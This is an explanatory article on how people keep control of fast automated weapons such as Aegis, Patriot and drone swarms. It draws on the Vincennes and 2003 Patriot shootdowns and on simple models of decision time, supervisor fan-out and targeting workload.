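# Human control of fast, interdependent autonomous military systems under time pressure

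## What it means for a person to control a fast weapon system

Human control of autonomous military systems means that the people accountable for a weapon can decide, on good grounds, what it attacks, while software does much of the work faster than they can follow. Keeping this control first became a problem in air defence, where armed forces have had weapons that can fire by themselves since about 1980. The problem now extends to drones and to programs that identify targets for military staff.

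A warship under attack illustrates most of the problem of controlling a fast weapon system. On 19 October 2023, the American destroyer USS Carney was in the Red Sea when, at about four in the afternoon, sailors heard an order to clear the weather decks (the open parts of the ship) and then heard their own missiles launching. Over ten hours, the crew shot down 15 drones and four cruise missiles that Houthi rebels had fired from Yemen (Rooney, *USS Carney*, 2024).

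Anti-ship ballistic missiles, which the Houthis also used, leave less time. The Carney's captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, told reporters that before firing at one, the crew had to determine whether it was inbound, whether the ship's weapons could reach it, and whether any sailor was still on deck. He said this took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish, according to *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024).

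Radar and software processing take up much of that interval. The radar detects an object, and the software turns successive echoes into a track, a running estimate of the object's position and heading. The software can then rank the tracks by threat and match weapons to them. Crews often have only seconds to decide whether to fire and with which weapon, according to CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*.

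The margin can be even smaller. CENTCOM (2024), the American military command for the Middle East, announced that the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a single Houthi cruise missile on 30 January 2024. The missile came within a nautical mile, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), and the ship stopped it with Phalanx, a short-range gun, although destroyers carry weapons that reach much farther. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, puts the speed of such missiles at around 1,100 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a missile covers the last mile in five or six seconds.

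### In, on and out of the loop

The US Navy has used the Phalanx gun since 1980. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that an operator normally controls the gun directly, but when more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch on an automatic mode in which the gun engages them by itself. In that mode Phalanx is an autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator.

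That wording follows the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises. States have not agreed on an international definition, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes this as a gap that the Pentagon's push for AI in weapons has exposed. In practice, these weapons differ from others because events in their surroundings trigger the attack, so the user does not know or choose the specific target, moment or place, according to Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Someone who switches Phalanx to automatic has decided that the gun will fire on whatever meets its criteria in the next few minutes, without knowing what that will be.

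Soldiers and engineers describe the person's role in relation to a loop, the cycle of detecting something, judging it and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system attacks by itself and nobody can intervene.

The weapon fires by itself in both of the last two, but Scharre (2023), who led the working group behind the Pentagon's original directive, distinguishes between them in a U.S. Army interview, *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*. People tell him that a ship's automatic defences already amount to a fully autonomous weapon. He replies that this would be true if the crew set the ship to its most automatic mode, pointed it at enemy territory and left the ship.

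Most people who work with automated weapons practise supervisory control, which means they direct and monitor automated systems instead of operating them by hand. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes automation as moving operators out of direct control and into this monitoring role. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with some 35 years of experience around air defence, thinks people are bad at this role because they must stay vigilant for long periods over a system that mostly works, then make a sudden, well-informed intervention.

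Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, would drop the "loop" vocabulary altogether. He argues that it implies continuous oversight of each shot, which even ordinary guided missiles do not have. He prefers "human judgment", meaning an informed decision by an accountable person before the use of force. For example, a commander authorises the mission, and an operator launches the weapon or switches on its automatic mode. His criticism of the labels is fair, since the person "on the loop" of a Phalanx may have five seconds to intervene. But his alternative depends heavily on the decision being informed, and a decision made before launch is informed only about the situations that the decider foresaw. Horowitz himself says it is easier to envisage autonomous weapons working well where the battlefield is "cleaner".

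### Aegis and Patriot

Much of the experience with such weapons comes from two American air-defence systems, one at sea and one on land.

Aegis is the US Navy's system for running a warship's defences as a whole, "from detection to kill" (U.S. Navy, *AEGIS Weapon System*, 2021). Its radar searches the sky, tracks more than 100 targets and guides missiles at the same time. A computerised command-and-decision element connects the radar to the weapons. The Navy commissioned the first Aegis ship, the cruiser USS Ticonderoga, in 1983. The Carney and the other destroyers of its class also carry the system.

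Aegis operators exercise much of their control in advance, by entering what the Navy calls doctrine statements. According to the training text *Fire Control Systems*, these define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. To give an invented example, a statement could have the system engage anything that approaches from one sector above a certain speed and gives no friendly identification signal. With suitable statements in force, the system can carry out a "fully automatic reaction" to an air attack. The crew can also do more of the work themselves. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, which contains Navy rules for technical manuals, calls for descriptions of what ship combat systems can do in manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation. Scharre calls the most automatic Aegis mode "auto-special".

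Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system, and eighteen countries operate it. *Patriot*, a reference page from the think tank CSIS, describes a typical battery as having a radar, a control station where the operators sit, several launchers, and power and support vehicles. Engineers designed the system to counter aircraft, and newer variants also engage ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to strike).

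Patriot's operators have two settings, described in the U.S. Army field manual *FM 44-15-1* (2016). Identification can be manual or automatic, and engagement can be semi-automatic or automatic. In semi-automatic engagement, the computer evaluates the tracks, works out which are hostile and in what order to shoot at them, and then waits for an operator to authorise the shot, so a human is in the loop. In automatic engagement, the system fires unless someone stops it, so the human is on the loop. Another U.S. Army manual, *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, states that the operator can override any automatic engagement decision.

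Hawley's account suggests that operators have less power over Patriot's automatic mode than they do on paper. He describes the mode as close to all-or-none, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement while it runs. A contractor's engineer told him this was because the logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-ballistic-missile system built to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Very little at that altitude is friendly or ambiguous. Patriot works lower down, among airliners, allied jets and clutter, and Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle" in that setting, meaning that they handle unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was to leave the automatic mode off. Crews switched it on during the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles were too fast for anyone to approve each step of the engagement.

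How much a supervisor can do thus depends a good deal on choices engineers made years earlier. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the same point in general terms, arguing that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field.

### Causing, stopping and understanding

Saying that a human controls a weapon may mean that the human starts the attack, can stop it, or knows enough about it to judge whether it should happen. One of these can be true without the others. Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile that picks its target with a computer-vision algorithm. The pilot starts the attack by launching the missile, but then nobody can call it back.

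To control a weapon, a person must understand an attack as well as be able to stop it. Suppose an automatic gun guards a harbour and one officer is on watch. Her screen shows "Track 14, hostile, firing in eight seconds" beside a button that holds fire. The button works, and eight seconds is long enough to press it. But she has only that line of text, and track 14 could be a missile or a medical helicopter with a broken transponder. She can press every time and leave the harbour undefended, never press, or guess. Under any of these policies, she is no more likely to spare a helicopter than a missile. A camera picture or a telephone line to the hospital would help her in a way that a faster button would not.

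After a Patriot system mistakenly shot down a British Tornado jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Hawley recounts, commanders wanted a second check before any further shot. They left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, his order caused the first available launcher to fire. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor instead found and destroyed a US Navy F-18.

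The director had caused the launch and could have stopped it, since Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight. An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand because he had not. But he did not understand what his order would do. Hawley thinks that he either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and the board's reasoning a case of hindsight bias, which seems right on his account. The system may have contained evidence for an abort, but the crew had only moments to find it and had been trained to trust the classification.

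Pentagon policy has long required "positive human control" of systems like Patriot but has not clearly defined the term. Hawley writes that in practice people consider the requirement met when there is little more than "a warm body" at the console. He adds that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

### Software that only recommends

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions for a person to approve. Unlike an autonomous weapon system, it does not attack anything. This distinction matters a lot in law and public debate, but within a machine the difference can be just a setting. A Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, describes a ship self-defence system that merges reports from several sensors into tracks and ranks the threats. It does the same analysis whether it then shows the operator a recommendation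 to engage or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons.

So the value of the approval depends on whether the person can catch the software's errors. Suppose that one in twenty of the targets the software labels hostile is not, and that the officer who approves them sees only the label and the software's confidence score. With no independent reason to reject any target, the officer approves them all, so the procedure records a human decision but removes no errors. More time, another source of information or a good knowledge of where the software tends to fail could help the officer catch some of them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes, makes the officer less likely to do so.

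The Pentagon plans to shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report on targeting principles that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The principles also warn against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. Asked about the document, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Even if that remains true, it is unclear how much that human will be able to check.

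### Two claims and three pressures

One recurring answer in military thinking is that checklists and mandatory procedures suffice, because if crews follow the right steps every time, nobody needs to reason about the whole system in nine seconds. Sailors from the Carney give this some support. One officer told Rooney that the crew "definitely fell back on their training". The 2003 shootdowns are evidence against it. Putting the launchers on standby was itself a procedure that commanders had added for safety, and the Army's own board criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley worries that a crew trained by drill becomes brittle in the same way as the software, able to handle the cases that the drill covers but not others.

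The other answer is that control needs a highly trained central staff who know the systems deeply and can see the whole fight. Expertise and centralisation are separable, and Hawley's account is more favourable to expertise than to centralisation. He argues strongly for operators who have practised on hard cases, and he complains that Army personnel practices move them on before they become proficient. After the loss of the F-18, however, the Air Force centralised control by withdrawing all authority to fire from Patriot units, even in self-defence, and reserving the decision for its own controllers. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the change in essence "took Patriot out of the fight". The Pentagon faces the question of whether to centralise again as it creates new organisations for these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous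 Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on one that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

Either answer has to work under the pressures of speed, number and interdependence that the supervisor of a weapon faces. These correspond to new difficulties for commanders listed in the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Reimagining Command and Control* (2024), which include an increase in "scale, scope, and speed" and a "complex interplay of capabilities".

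Speed shortens the time people have to look, think and act, and they must divide that time when there are more objects to deal with. The Carney's 19 targets came over ten hours, but a large salvo of ballistic missiles could arrive almost at once. Despite his warnings, Hawley accepts that near-autonomous operation is necessary against such a salvo, because operators who insisted on handling each engagement would be overwhelmed.

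Interdependence is harder to see from a console because it lies in how one system's state affects another's. In 2003, commanders had chosen the batteries' mode, the launchers were on standby for a sensible reason, and the director understood his order to be a routine precaution. Combined with the false track, these conditions led to a launch.

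## How much time a supervisor has to decide

The decision window is the time between a usable warning and the last moment a decision can take effect. It is shorter than the time to impact because the sensors take some of that time to produce the warning and the interceptor takes some to reach its target.

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 27 km away, flying straight at the ship at 300 metres a second. The crew must stop it at least 3 km out with an interceptor that flies at 900 metres a second, and the system needs 10 seconds to form a track. The missile takes 80 seconds to fly the 24 km to the 3 km line. The interceptor takes 3.3 seconds to reach that line, so it has to launch 3.3 seconds before the missile gets there. Subtracting those 3.3 seconds and the 10 seconds of tracking leaves about 67 seconds for people to decide. In general:

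*decision window = (detection range − minimum range) ÷ missile speed − minimum range ÷ interceptor speed − tracking time*

A missile flying at 900 metres a second covers the 24 km in 26.7 seconds. The other two terms stay the same, so only about 13 seconds remain. Tripling the missile's speed has cut the decision time by four-fifths. A shorter detection range also reduces it. A missile that skims the sea stays below the horizon until it is close, and if the radar first detected the faster missile at 15 km, the crew would have no time to decide. Software that formed the track in five seconds instead of ten would give the crew five more seconds, so faster machines can lengthen the time people have to decide as well as shorten it.

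The calculation is generous to the crew. It assumes one missile, one shot and no delay between an officer's order and the launch.

### How quickly people can take over

Within the window, a supervisor has to notice the warning, understand it, choose a response and carry it out. Understanding it requires situation awareness, or knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to follow. Researchers have timed this process many times in drivers taking back control from automated cars.

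In a typical experiment, participants sit in a simulator while a simulated car drives itself, often as they do another task. Then an alarm sounds or an obstacle appears, and the experimenters measure how long the participant takes to brake, steer or press a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 such studies. The average times it cites range from 0.87 seconds, when participants only had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, when a countdown gave them a minute. People took over faster in urgent situations, after an audible or vibrating alert, and if they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment. They were slower when holding a phone or other device.

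Drivers also tend to use the time they have. Zhang and colleagues summarise a review by Eriksson and Stanton, in which the average takeover took 1.14 seconds when drivers had three seconds' warning and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. A driver who responds quickly to a short warning may therefore still have had a use for more time.

Average takeover times are a poor guide to safety because the accidents happen to the slowest people. In an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers needed from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take over from the automation when nothing was urgent, according to Claims Journal (2017), and the two warned against designing for the average. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, add that the 129-study analysis covered how fast people took over, not how well. Understanding the road seems to take longer than taking the wheel. Lu, Happee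 and de Winter (2020) estimate that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain situation awareness.

These numbers apply only loosely to weapons. A missile operator is trained, on duty and usually facing the display when the alarm comes, so they should notice it and reach for the controls sooner than a driver with a phone would. Understanding the alarm could take much longer, because the operator sees a symbol and has to infer from speed, height and radio codes what it represents, while a driver can see that a car has stopped. A driver who is unsure can also usually brake. An air-defence crew has no equivalent, since holding fire may lose the ship and firing may kill the passengers of an airliner. The driving results are probably most useful as a rough minimum. If distracted people need seven seconds to make sense of a road, a crew that has just turned from another task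 is unlikely to make sense of a crowded airspace in less.

### Seven minutes aboard USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes had minutes to decide whether to fire and still shot down an airliner. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. Two missiles from the Vincennes destroyed the Airbus and killed all 290 people on board, according to the American diplomatic history association ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014).

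Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team combined the ship's data tapes with crew testimony. The table follows their timeline, with distances in nautical miles.

| Time (GMT) | Distance | Recorded altitude | Aboard the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Just after take-off | The radar detects the aircraft. An operator marks it "unknown, assumed enemy". |
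| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 ft | The identification supervisor has checked the airline timetable. The flight is 27 minutes late. |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 ft | The crew sends its first radio warning, on a military frequency. |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | The identification supervisor reports a military transponder code and a possible F-14 fighter. One of the ship's guns jams. |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | The ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. An officer calls out that it may be a commercial flight, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge him. |
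| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 ft | The captain holds fire. The aircraft does not answer further warnings. |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft | Late in this minute, the captain hears that the aircraft is descending and decides to fire. |
| 06:54 | 10 at launch | 12,950 ft | Two missiles leave the ship. They hit at 8 miles and 13,500 ft. |

The F-14 label came from the way the identification console worked. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code, and the Airbus sent a civilian code throughout. But the console queried a fixed area that did not move with the aircraft the supervisor had selected. He left the area set to Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, and Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered with a code that the crew knew Iranian F-14s used.

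The reports of a descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a sailor whose own console showed a steady climb. He was sure that an F-14 was attacking and broke into the voice circuit at every opening to warn the officers, reportedly yelling by the end. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new data to fit what they expect. Fogarty also allowed that the sailor might simply have mistaken decreasing range for decreasing altitude.

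The officer advising the captain on air threats could have caught the error by checking the altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed the report on without looking. The captain, Will Rogers, was watching the gunboats. He had known of the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire, but General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, estimated that Rogers actually had less than a minute to decide.

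The ship's radar data were correct throughout, and Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on them alone. But the equipment's design also contributed. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, and the identification console made it easy to attach a code picked up from the ground to an aircraft in the air. Fogarty asked the Navy to look at both problems.

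A longer window alone probably would not have saved the airliner. Checking the altitude would have taken a second or two, and the crew had much longer than that. More than nine hours after the shootdown, a written report from the ship still described the aircraft as descending at 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one operator's memory of that figure to 33 seconds after the hit, when the wreckage was falling. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also told the public at first that the aircraft had been diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

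Sailors aboard USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, watched the same aircraft for the same few minutes, and some of them recognised it as a civilian flight. The Sides was not in a gun battle, and its captain judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because its course would not bring it close to his ship.

### Who sets the pace

Time pressure on a supervisor can come from physics, an opponent or the supervisor's own side. Commanders can do far more about some of these sources than others.

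Once a projectile is in the air, its flight time limits how long a supervisor has to decide. Systems such as Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect armoured vehicles, destroy incoming rockets in milliseconds, according to *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article from Americans for Responsible Innovation. Guns that defend bases against rockets and mortar shells fire within seconds of detection. Nobody can usefully approve each shot, so any human judgment has to come before someone switches the system on.

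An opponent determines how much time a supervisor has when a target may escape or attack first, as in hunting a mobile missile launcher, aerial combat and most firefights on the ground. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes commanding a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a battle. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, and his snipers and machine gunners both reported movement. He authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. This time pressure is less rigid than a missile's flight time because a commander can sometimes take cover, pull back or let a target go, although each option has drawbacks.

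Commanders choose their own pace when they approve a list of buildings to bomb over the coming days, because a building will usually still be there in an hour. If an analyst has only seconds to review each one, the cause is how many strikes someone wants and how many analysts they have assigned. The target approval rates that journalists have reported from Gaza and Iran largely reflect these choices, though some of the targets were people, who can move.

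The categories can overlap. A high rate of strikes may be an advantage because it leaves the enemy less time to recover. A side that expects its opponent to automate also has a reason to automate first. Commanders therefore have some grounds for describing a pace they chose as one the enemy forced on them. It still makes sense to ask what would be lost by taking ten more minutes to decide, which is often very little when the target is a warehouse.

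The Vincennes faced all of these pressures. The aircraft was closing at five or six miles a minute, and the gunboats were occupying the captain's attention. The time to decide was also short because the ship was so close to the airport. Crowe noted that operating near a land airfield reduces the main benefit of long-range radar, which is extra time, and he attributed this to geography. But the ship was there partly by choice. ADST places it in Iranian territorial waters, pursuing the gunboats, while its crew said in radio warnings that it was in international waters.

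Ramos would sort tasks by how cluttered the surroundings are. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, but not in close ground combat, where the enemy hides among civilians. This seems broadly right, but airspace can be crowded too. In one week of July 1988, the Omani air traffic centre near the Strait handled at least 1,775 commercial flights. The hardest cases for human control are probably those like Flight 655, where there is little time to decide and the airspace is full of civilians.

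### A minimum of five seconds

Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that Congress require by law at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack itself. Human approval would become the default, and fully autonomous attacks would need a specific justification. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, as long as Congress was notified, and defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

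ARI bases the number on three pieces of evidence. The first is driving research, including Lu, Coster and de Winter's *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), which ARI cites for the claim that people cannot build even minimal awareness in less than about three seconds and that extra time helps up to about seven. The second is research on combat identification, which ARI uses to set an upper limit because soldiers became worse at telling friend from foe when position updates were delayed by about ten seconds. The third is the 2003 shootdown of a British Tornado by a Patriot battery whose operator had less than ten seconds to decide.

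This is weak support for a specific figure. If anything, the Tornado case suggests a longer window, and ARI itself argues that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot process and override a recommendation. It replies that five seconds "doesn't fix that problem" but makes a fix possible. The upper limit has a different weakness. It is hard to infer the harm of taking ten seconds to think about a current position from the harm of using a position that is ten seconds out of date, because time to think is an opportunity and an outdated position is bad information.

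The exemptions also remove most cases in which physics limits the time to decide, which is where five seconds would make the largest difference. The rule still covers many decisions about buildings, vehicles and people for which a reviewer could have minutes or hours, and five seconds is far too little for those. A five-second minimum would at least rule out instant approval, though the Vincennes would easily have met it. ARI says that the services could require more time, but an organisation in a hurry could treat the legal minimum as the normal amount.

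The argument against a review step is that it can lose the engagement. In the fast missile example, if the crew uses all 13 of its available seconds and then waits five more, the interceptor meets the missile at 750 metres instead of 3 km, which may be too close to protect the ship from debris. Jamming can be worse than delay, since a drone that needs approval can't attack at all if its link is broken. ARI accepts both the jamming problem and the risk that a fixed delay would put American forces at a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian systems without one.

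Crowe made a version of this argument in defence of Rogers. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked another American ship, USS Stark, in May 1987, the Navy made clear to its captains that they need not wait to be shot at. Crowe wrote that Rogers could not both protect his crew and resolve every ambiguity in the time he had. He also doubted that the correct altitude would have changed the decision, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crist disagreed, and thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe is right that waiting is risky, but this is a weaker defence of the officer who could have read the altitude without delaying the decision.

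A required delay matters more when a crew has less time to decide. A five-second minimum makes almost no difference to a crew with 67 seconds, and even with 13 seconds it does harm only if they would otherwise have approved the shot sooner. The harm grows quickly when one person must decide on several targets. An officer who spent five seconds on each of ten attacking boats, one after another, would need 50 seconds.

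## How many systems and decisions one person can supervise

A person supervising several systems has to divide time among them. Fan-out is the number of systems one person can supervise without neglecting any. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* estimates it from two lengths of time.

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its supervisor stops attending to it. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that drives in whatever direction the user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. If it usually stops after about a minute, its neglect time is about a minute. Interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to get the robot working properly again. Most of that time is spent thinking, because the supervisor has to pick the robot that needs help, understand its situation, plan what it should do and turn the plan into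 commands.

*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

If each robot can run alone for 60 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 10 seconds of the supervisor's help (the interaction time), one person can supervise seven robots (the fan-out). After helping one robot, the supervisor has 60 seconds to help the other six before the first needs help again.

Neglect time and interaction time both depend on the supervisor as well as the robot. Supervisors who distrust a robot step in sooner, which shortens its neglect time. Interaction time grows with the size of the group, because the supervisor has more robots to choose from and more to remember. Olsen and Goodrich think that having to understand a robot's situation afresh after each switch probably limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are. If supervising a group raised the interaction time from 10 to 15 seconds, fan-out would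 fall from seven to five.

### Vehicles that wait for help

The formula assumes that each robot gets help the moment it needs it. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds the time vehicles spend waiting to the formula. A vehicle may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or has not noticed a problem.

*fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

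If each robot in the example waited 5 seconds in the queue and another 10 seconds for the supervisor to notice it, fan-out would be 60 ÷ 25 + 1, or 3.4, so the supervisor could look after three robots instead of seven.

To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew planned routes by themselves. The participants changed the routes when threats or targets changed, and in most versions of the experiment they also gave the commands to arm and fire.

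Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in the queue. Typically, a participant forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a threat area. Participants spent an average of 82 seconds working on a drone's problem.

In the most automated version, the software armed and fired by itself unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds. The participant was therefore on the loop, and only had to judge whether each attack was appropriate and keep the routes up to date. Participants still missed problems, even though the automation should have freed a lot of their attention. Adding the waits to the formula lowered predicted capacity by 36 per cent, or by 67 per cent with less effective decision support.

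One aid seems to have backfired. It highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and recommended schedule changes to spread the work out. Participants became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so this comparison is tentative, but it suggests that handling advice about workload can become a large part of an operator's work.

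### Why a busy supervisor falls behind

Random timing causes long waits even when a supervisor can, on average, keep up. Engineers treat the supervisor as a queue with one server, an approach that Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* applies to one operator with a mixed team of air, surface and underwater vehicles. In the simplest version, requests arrive at random, and the time each one takes also varies at random around an average. Then:

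*average wait = average handling time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)*

The busy share is the fraction of time the supervisor spends handling requests. The waits below are for an average handling time of 10 seconds.

| Busy share | A request arrives, on average, every | Average wait before the supervisor starts on it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 70% | 14 seconds | 23 seconds |
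| 90% | 11 seconds | 90 seconds |
| 95% | 10.5 seconds | 190 seconds |

Going from 50 to 90 per cent busy means handling less than twice as many requests, but the average wait becomes nine times as long. The reason is that a supervisor can't save up idle time for later. When several requests happen to arrive close together, only spare time can clear the backlog. A backlog of 30 seconds' work takes about a minute to clear for a supervisor who is busy half the time, and about five minutes for one who is busy 90 per cent of the time. More requests are likely to bunch together in those five minutes. (If every request took exactly 10 seconds, the waits would be half as long, but they would grow in the same way.)

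Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the original example, a supervisor with seven robots is busy all the time, spending 10 seconds on each robot in every 70-second cycle. With five robots, the supervisor would be busy about 71 per cent of the time, and with four, 57 per cent. A 70 per cent limit would therefore allow at most four robots.

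### When everything needs attention at once

These calculations assume that the robots need help independently of one another. That assumption fails for seven drones that rely on the same satellite signal, because if an enemy jams the signal, all seven need help at once. If the supervisor spends 10 seconds on each drone, the last one waits a minute.

Average workload does not show this. If the jamming happens once an hour and the drones otherwise need no attention, the supervisor is busy for only 70 seconds an hour, about 2 per cent of the time. A planner who looked only at that average might well assign more drones.

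The decision window limits how many simultaneous requests one person can handle. In the missile example from the previous section, the crew had 67 seconds to decide about the slower missile. An officer who took 10 seconds over each decision could deal with six such missiles arriving at once, but only one of the faster missiles, which allowed 13 seconds. Systems that share a signal, a data link or an area of sky tend to need attention at the same time, and what the supervisor does for one may create a problem for another, which can lead to unforeseen accidents.

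Understanding several events at once is hard even for people who don't have to act on them. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed recordings of simulated drone missions to 26 students taking a course on drone software. The drones changed their behaviour by themselves and displayed explanations, for example that one was flying lower because it had detected mist. When asked to describe what was happening, 83 per cent of the students could not understand or check all the simultaneous events.

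Agrawal and Cleland-Huang responded by showing a detailed explanation only when a drone's confidence in its decision was low. This gives the supervisor less to read, but it works only if the drone's confidence is low when its decision is wrong. In one of their scenarios, a drone misidentified a ball as a person and began to track it. If a drone made that mistake with high confidence, the new display would give the supervisor less reason to check.

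### One person and a hundred robots

Field trials have nevertheless put one person in charge of far more than seven vehicles. In OFFSET, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, teams deployed swarms of ground robots and drones at US Army urban training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the commander of one swarm during the final exercise. The commander's workload, estimated by an algorithm that combined five components, often crossed the threshold for overload. The commander still completed the missions, and Adams and colleagues concluded that one person can deploy 100 robots of different kinds.

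The commander did this by making decisions about groups of robots. According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), the commander loaded a mission plan, which the team could test beforehand with virtual vehicles, and then launched all or part of it through a virtual-reality display. During the mission, the commander could also assign tactics and either choose the vehicles or let the software choose them. In an account from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments, and says no single human could drive so many vehicles individually.

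Another OFFSET team tested whether a single operator could command more than 150 autonomous vehicles in tactical manoeuvres (*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, 2023).

These trials are good evidence that one person can start and redirect a large swarm, but much weaker evidence that one person can judge what each member of it does. Approving one action by each of 100 robots, at 10 seconds per approval, would have taken the commander almost 17 minutes. The number of vehicles per person is therefore a misleading measure of control without a description of what the person decides. If the robots were armed and chose their own targets, the single decision to select the play "search this block" would have to cover every attack during the search.

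A swarm's size can also change during a mission, as drones crash or reinforcements arrive. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) studied this online with 34 members of the public. Each participant watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the participant reported its colour and rated the mental effort. Participants did not have to decide what any drone should do.

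When the swarm shrank by two drones from one clip to the next, participants tended to report at least as much effort as people who had watched the smaller number all along. This suggests that losing a few drones may not immediately relieve a tired supervisor. But when the swarm changed by eight or more drones, accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases. Hunt and colleagues describe the results for small changes as modest and note that software can do most monitoring of this kind. They also reject the idea of a universal limit on how many drones one person can manage, since the limit varies with the task, the controls and how the swarm behaves.

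### Seconds per target

People who approve targets face the same arithmetic, with proposals taking the place of vehicles. The average time they have for each one is:

*time per target = number of reviewers × working seconds per reviewer ÷ number of targets*

Ten reviewers who each work eight hours a day have 80 hours between them. If software proposes 100 targets a day, they can spend 48 minutes on each. With 1,000 targets this falls to just under five minutes, and with 10,000 to 29 seconds. If two people must check every target, each has half as long. Software can propose many more targets with little extra effort, so the time for each one shrinks unless someone adds reviewers or discards some proposals unreviewed.

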